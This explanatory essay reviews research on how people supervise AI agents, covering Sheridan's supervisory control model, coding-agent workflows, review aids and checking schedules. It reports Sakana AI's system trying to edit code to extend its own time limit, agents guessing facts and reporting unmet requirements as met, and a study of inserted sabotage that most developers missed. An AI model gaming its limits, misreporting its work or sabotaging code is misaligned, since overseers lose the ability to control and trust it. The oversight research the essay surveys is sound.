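Trust and reliance do not always change together. In the first of two experiments by Chen and colleagues, with 470 people, those who watched a video presenting language models as tools rated their trust in the output at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 for those who watched a video presenting them as companions. Yet in the second experiment, which used the fictitious assistant Theta, the videos did not measurably change overall reliance. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose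 between pairs of invented products, one described in human terms ("knows", "decides") and the other not. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product described in human terms, although the wording seemed to matter for some products.

The evidence that wording changes whom people hold responsible is more consistent. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had people read about a "Dr. AI" that gave dangerous health advice. When the text described the AI as an agent instead of an instrument, readers assigned less responsibility to the company that made it. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* reports a similar experiment in which people assigned more responsibility to an AI system described as an artist than to one described as an artist's tool.

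Wiles and colleagues tested the newest label, "AI employee", on 813 managers who review documents for a living. The managers had up to 20 minutes to check five documents with built-in errors. The documents were identical, but the managers read that the drafts came from an AI tool, an AI employee called ALEX-3 or a human employee called Alex.

Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference to any main outcome, but differences appeared among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts. In this group, managers told about a tool scored 44 out of 100 for accuracy, and those who read that ALEX-3 had written the drafts scored about 7 points lower. The ALEX-3 group was also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for a further review, and assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI. The human label produced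 no comparable drop in accuracy.

The labels also came with different histories. The managers read that they had only recently started using the tool, but that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Human Alex had also been there for six months, so length of service alone cannot explain the result. The small size of the group is a greater concern. If 23% of the 813 managers worked in such organisations, as in the wider survey, only about 60 of those managers saw each label. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not account for the pattern.

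*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), BCG's summary of the study its researchers helped run, reports that managers found 18% fewer errors when the AI was "framed as an employee", but does not mention that the effect was absent in the full sample. On this evidence, firms that have never put an agent on their org chart have little reason to worry about the word "employee", but those that have should consider Wiles and colleagues' suggestion to pair each agent with a person accountable for its work.

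## Supervisory control and AI agents

Someone accountable for an agent's work has to supervise it, and human factors researchers have long described what supervising a machine involves. Thomas Sheridan, who helped invent the ten-level scale, explained how people direct autopilots and industrial robots without operating them by hand.

### Five functions and two loops

Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions. For a pilot using an autopilot, they might look like this:

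1. Planning is working out what the machine can do and deciding on the goal, the limits and the approach. The pilot chooses a route.
2. Teaching is turning the plan into instructions that the machine can carry out. The pilot enters the route as a list of waypoints.
3. Monitoring is checking whether the work is going as intended. The pilot compares the aircraft's position with the route.
4. Intervening is changing the instructions or taking control. The pilot enters new waypoints, or flies by hand.
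5. Learning is thinking back over the job to plan the next one better.

Two loops connect these functions. The inner loop goes from intervening back to teaching and can repeat many times in one job, for instance each time a pilot enters new waypoints to avoid a storm. The outer loop goes from learning back to planning, so it connects one job to the next.

A chat assistant fits this account poorly. It does nothing between messages, so the user has nothing to monitor. An agent fits much better, because it keeps working while the user does something else. The tenant can tell her agent to claim the full £900, read some of what it sends, and correct it if it offers to settle. Software developers do something similar when they give an agent a goal, leave it to work for hours, and then correct the result.

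### Seven stages for coding agents

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, studied how closely developers' supervision matches Sheridan's account. The 19 participants had at least three years' experience and regularly used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Each worked for about 40 minutes on a task from their own project while thinking aloud, then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers combined the diagrams and observations into seven stages.

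| Sheridan's function | What developers did with coding agents |
|---|---|
| Plan | Planned, often in several rounds with the agent's help |
| Teach | Gave the first instructions as part of the plan, and taught separately only to correct the agent |
| Monitor | Monitored the agent, waited while it worked unwatched, and reviewed the finished work |
| Intervene | Sent a correction, or fixed the problem by hand |
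| Learn | Sometimes updated the files that guide the agent on later jobs |

Teaching merged into planning because an agent can act on a plan written in ordinary language. Waiting became a separate stage because developers often stopped watching. Some started another agent, and one said he might watch YouTube. Sheridan treated reviewing as part of monitoring, but these developers treated it as its own job that began when the agent finished.

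This version keeps both loops. In the inner loop, a developer sends a correction, monitors or waits again, and then reviews the new result. The outer loop now runs partly through files where developers record preferences, project rules and past mistakes for the agent to read.

The researchers showed participants Sheridan's model before asking them to draw their own, and acknowledge that this may have influenced the diagrams. The diagrams' resemblance to Sheridan's model is therefore weak evidence that the model fits. The differences are better evidence, because participants added waiting and reviewing even though the model they had seen included neither. The sessions were also short, so Park and colleagues did not observe anyone supervising an agent for a whole workday.

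They then applied the seven stages to 102 discussion threads on Reddit. In the 30 threads they coded first, they marked 1,114 passages about supervision. Reviewing accounted for 366, updating files for 230, planning for 204, teaching for 127, waiting for 74, monitoring for 73 and manual fixes for 40.

Passages about reviewing were five times as common as passages about monitoring. Developers may not spend five times as long reviewing as monitoring, since people write about what they find difficult or interesting. The researchers also chose the threads in which a language model had tagged the most passages as being about supervision. Still, the counts fit the diagrams, in which much of the supervisor's work came after the agent had stopped.

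### Rules in place of watching

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that Sheridan developed his theory for computers controlling physical equipment, where it is clear whether the machine is doing the right thing. Software is a favourable case for the theory because a developer can test the result.

Baum and colleagues' main example is an agent that handles email for the head of a research group. It answers routine messages, arranges meetings and declines unimportant requests, dozens of times an hour. If she approves each message, she saves little time. If she looks only at weekly summaries, she may find out too late that the agent has told a journalist about unpublished work. They conclude that agents complicate monitoring more than any other supervisory function, because watching them closely removes the benefit of delegating.

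They propose moving most of the control to before and after the agent's work. The research leader would write an "agenda" of rules, limits, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Writing it combines Sheridan's planning and teaching. Afterwards she would inspect the records and revise the agenda, which corresponds to learning. She would still intervene during the work, but mainly when one of her conditions required it.

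The proposal makes sense for actions that a rule can describe exactly, such as sending an attachment to someone outside the university. It is weaker for a rule like "ask me about anything sensitive", because the agent has to judge what is sensitive, which is the kind of judgement she wanted to oversee. Agents may also get round a rule, so a limit protects the user only if the agent cannot change it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of an automated research system by the company Sakana AI. When its experiments ran over the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

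Baum and colleagues wrote a philosophical paper and did not test whether people can write such an agenda. The research leader knows her field's confidentiality rules well enough to try. The tenant would have to foresee what might go wrong in a deposit dispute, which is much harder for someone who has never had one.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) raise the broader objection that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission learn to approve without reading, which they call approval fatigue. Users also get less practice at the work the agent does, so they become worse at spotting mistakes. Developers may then train new versions on users' careless approvals, which rewards agents for writing confident summaries that are easy to approve.

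Every step is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. The loss of practice resembles what researchers have found with older automation. Some of the newer evidence, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, is about people using AI to do a task rather than supervising an agent. Mitchell and colleagues themselves describe the training loop as potential. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't rule adaptation out.

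Passi helped write both papers, so they are not independent, but the Data & Society report adds fieldwork in a biology laboratory. It argues that a person can intervene effectively only if they know what the agent can do, can see what it is doing, and can control it. Companies find it easier to add a pause button or a confirmation prompt than to provide a usable account of what the agent has done, so users can often stop an agent but lack the information to know when they should.

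### How well people review an agent's work

If people watch an agent less, more depends on how well they review the result, but few seem to review all of it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot checks and rules of thumb. One rule of thumb, according to Mitchell and colleagues, is to assume that an agent will do what its plan says.

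Reviewing all the messages AI agents exchange can take far longer than the question justifies. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that was asked which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make review easier in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that browses the web and displays its steps and screenshots.

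In the first study, people used the agent without modifications. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

In the second study, people judged an agent's finished work using three kinds of summary. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps looked reasonable.

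The researchers then added the checklist to the original display, linked each item to the evidence for it, and compared the new version with the original. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each version, two right and two wrong.

| | Original display | With linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
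| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48 per version. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each version. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting right answers that people using the original display had rejected. When people caught a wrong answer, they took about 41 seconds less with the checklist, but with so few participants this could be chance.

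The clearest effect was therefore unwelcome. People who missed an error were more confident that there was none, although the lower end of the confidence interval for this effect was barely above zero. The green check marks may have contributed. The researchers had added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a check mark.

Checking only the result would not solve the problem. In one of the biology laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then combined the averages, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the team found the mistake only by examining the agent's steps. A reviewer therefore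 needs to look at the steps, but in the study with the summaries, the flowchart of steps was the least helpful for catching errors.

Deliberate sabotage may be harder still to notice. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage an agent had inserted. Even when a monitoring system warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

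### How often an agent should ask

A user who checks an agent's work only at the end may have to throw much of it away, but checking after every step can take as much effort as doing the work herself. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants usually looked at the result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there.

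Suppose the user has checked everything up to step i, and the agent will next ask her to check at step j. The time she can expect to spend on checking and repairs from there to the end of the job is

T(i, j) = C + P · V(j) + Σ F(m) · [D(m) + K + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and

- C is the time the check itself takes
- P is the chance that every step since the last check is right
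- V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, with the later checks placed as well as possible
- F(m) is the chance that the first mistake is at step m
- D(m) is the time to look through the steps one by one until she reaches it
- K is the time to explain the correction
- R(m) is the time the agent takes to redo steps m to j.

The first two terms cover the case with no mistakes, and the sum covers every place where the first mistake could occur. A program works backwards from the end of the job and chooses the next check that makes T smallest.

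One of the experiment's tasks was filling an online shopping cart in eight steps. Each step had an assumed 87.5% chance of success, so the chance of getting all eight right was 34%. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at step 1 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo all eight steps, which takes 160 seconds. A check after step 3 would reduce this to 60 seconds. But if the mistake is at step 8, the early check only adds time.

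Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, both with the model's checks and with a single check at the end. The model's checks reduced the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They shortened it by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine people preferred the model's checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

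In the model, a user who checks a step can always tell whether it is right, but real users sometimes can't. In the eight-person study, participants failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials, and participants in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed nearly half of the wrong answers. That makes checking less useful than the model implies. Six of each participant's seven trials also contained a mistake, so checking was useful more often than it would be with a better agent.

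The model also measures only time. The agent can refill a shopping cart, but it can't undo accepting the landlord's £600. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions could include other consequences and require a check before any high-stakes action, however reliable the agent is.

### Several agents at once

While an agent works, its user can start another. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Most ran two to four at a time, most commonly three. They started extra sessions mainly to fill time spent waiting. They missed agents that had stalled or needed an answer, and forgot which session was doing what.

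The maximum number of agents one person can supervise depends on how long each agent works and how long its results take to review. If an agent works for 20 minutes and its user needs 5 minutes to review the result, she can keep five agents busy. If the agent works for an hour and the review still takes 5 minutes, she can keep 13 busy. But if the review takes 15 minutes because there is more to check, she can again keep only five busy. Longer runs therefore let people supervise more agents only if review time grows proportionally less than run time.

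A user cannot keep up with coding agents by reading everything as it appears. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that the agents write six to nine times as fast as adults usually read. The team therefore built a tool that plans which jobs depend on one another, logs each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents are waiting for the user. Sixteen developers tried it for 20 minutes on six small programming jobs, and spent another 20 minutes on similar jobs without it.

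| Average | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Mental effort of tracking the agents (1 to 7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Disruption from switching between sessions (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 2.69 |
| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help (1 to 7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control of the agents (1 to 7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

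All the differences except the last were statistically significant. People with the tool ran more agents with less effort, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. One person who preferred working without the tool said it led to "not thinking as hard".

Participants rated their own workload, and the researchers had built the tool they were testing. More importantly, participants did not have to review any code. Developers on Reddit discussed reviewing more than any other stage, so the experiment left out what may be the hardest part of the job. The tool made it easier to know what several agents were doing, but judging whether they were doing it well takes more than that.

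The effect on people who supervise agents every day is less clear. Hendrick's *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation* describes a survey of nearly 1,500 full-time workers that the consultancy BCG published in March 2026. People who had to monitor AI agents closely reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people with less demanding uses of AI. The survey cannot show that monitoring caused these differences, because employers may tend to assign it to people with harder jobs. Workers who used AI to get rid of repetitive tasks reported less burnout.

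### Which of the five functions carry over

Planning carries over best, and it seems to matter more with agents than it did with autopilots. Developers in the Reddit threads told the agent what to do and what not to do, named the files it could change, and stated in one line what would count as finished. Some said that a thorough plan let an agent work for days without interruption. Park and colleagues leave the question of whether more planning reduces corrections to later studies. Good planning also takes knowledge of the job. The tenant cannot tell her agent to file a claim by Friday if she doesn't know there is a deadline, so she might do better to start from a plan written by a housing charity.

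Teaching partly applies to AI agents. A pilot has to translate a route into waypoints and may notice while doing so that something is missing. An agent accepts a vague request and guesses at the missing details, so the user may discover a misunderstanding only when reviewing the work. Developers then finish the teaching in follow-up messages. Sheridan's inner loop still describes this process, but it often starts after the agent has finished instead of while it is working.

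Sheridan's account of monitoring fits agents poorly, because few people watch an agent continuously and nobody can read everything it writes. Classical findings about why people stop checking a reliable machine fit much better. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices. It concludes that agents make it harder for operators to understand the system and leave them less time to intervene, so testers cannot assume that an operator's presence ensures human oversight. It does not assess how to test the supervision itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing this by planting known errors in an agent's work and seeing whether the supervisor catches them.

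Instead of watching their agents, some developers use automated checks that work more like alarms. They have one agent look for others that have stalled, or set up a program that runs the relevant test after every edit.

In Sheridan's account, intervening includes both changing the instructions and taking control. Anyone can change the instructions, and agents make this easier than most classical machines did. Taking control requires the skill to do the job. A developer can correct a line of code faster than she can explain the correction, whereas a tenant relying on an agent for a legal argument cannot take it over. Intervention also has to come in time. Developers can usually undo a bad change to a program, but a user has to step in before an agent sends an email or agrees to a settlement, either by requiring her approval or by setting a rule that forbids the action.

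Lessons from a job can now be kept in a file as well as in the supervisor's memory. One developer keeps a file in which the agent records every mistake it makes, which can improve the next job even if the developer has forgotten the last one. But Sheridan meant learning to improve the supervisor's understanding of the process, and a file does not ensure that. Some developers deliberately protect their own understanding. One occasionally rewrites a risky piece of the program without the agent, "just to keep the map in my head". The outer loop also depends on the machine staying much the same from one job to the next. After an update, a rule written to prevent the old model's mistakes may no longer be needed, and the file will contain no warning of the new model's mistakes.
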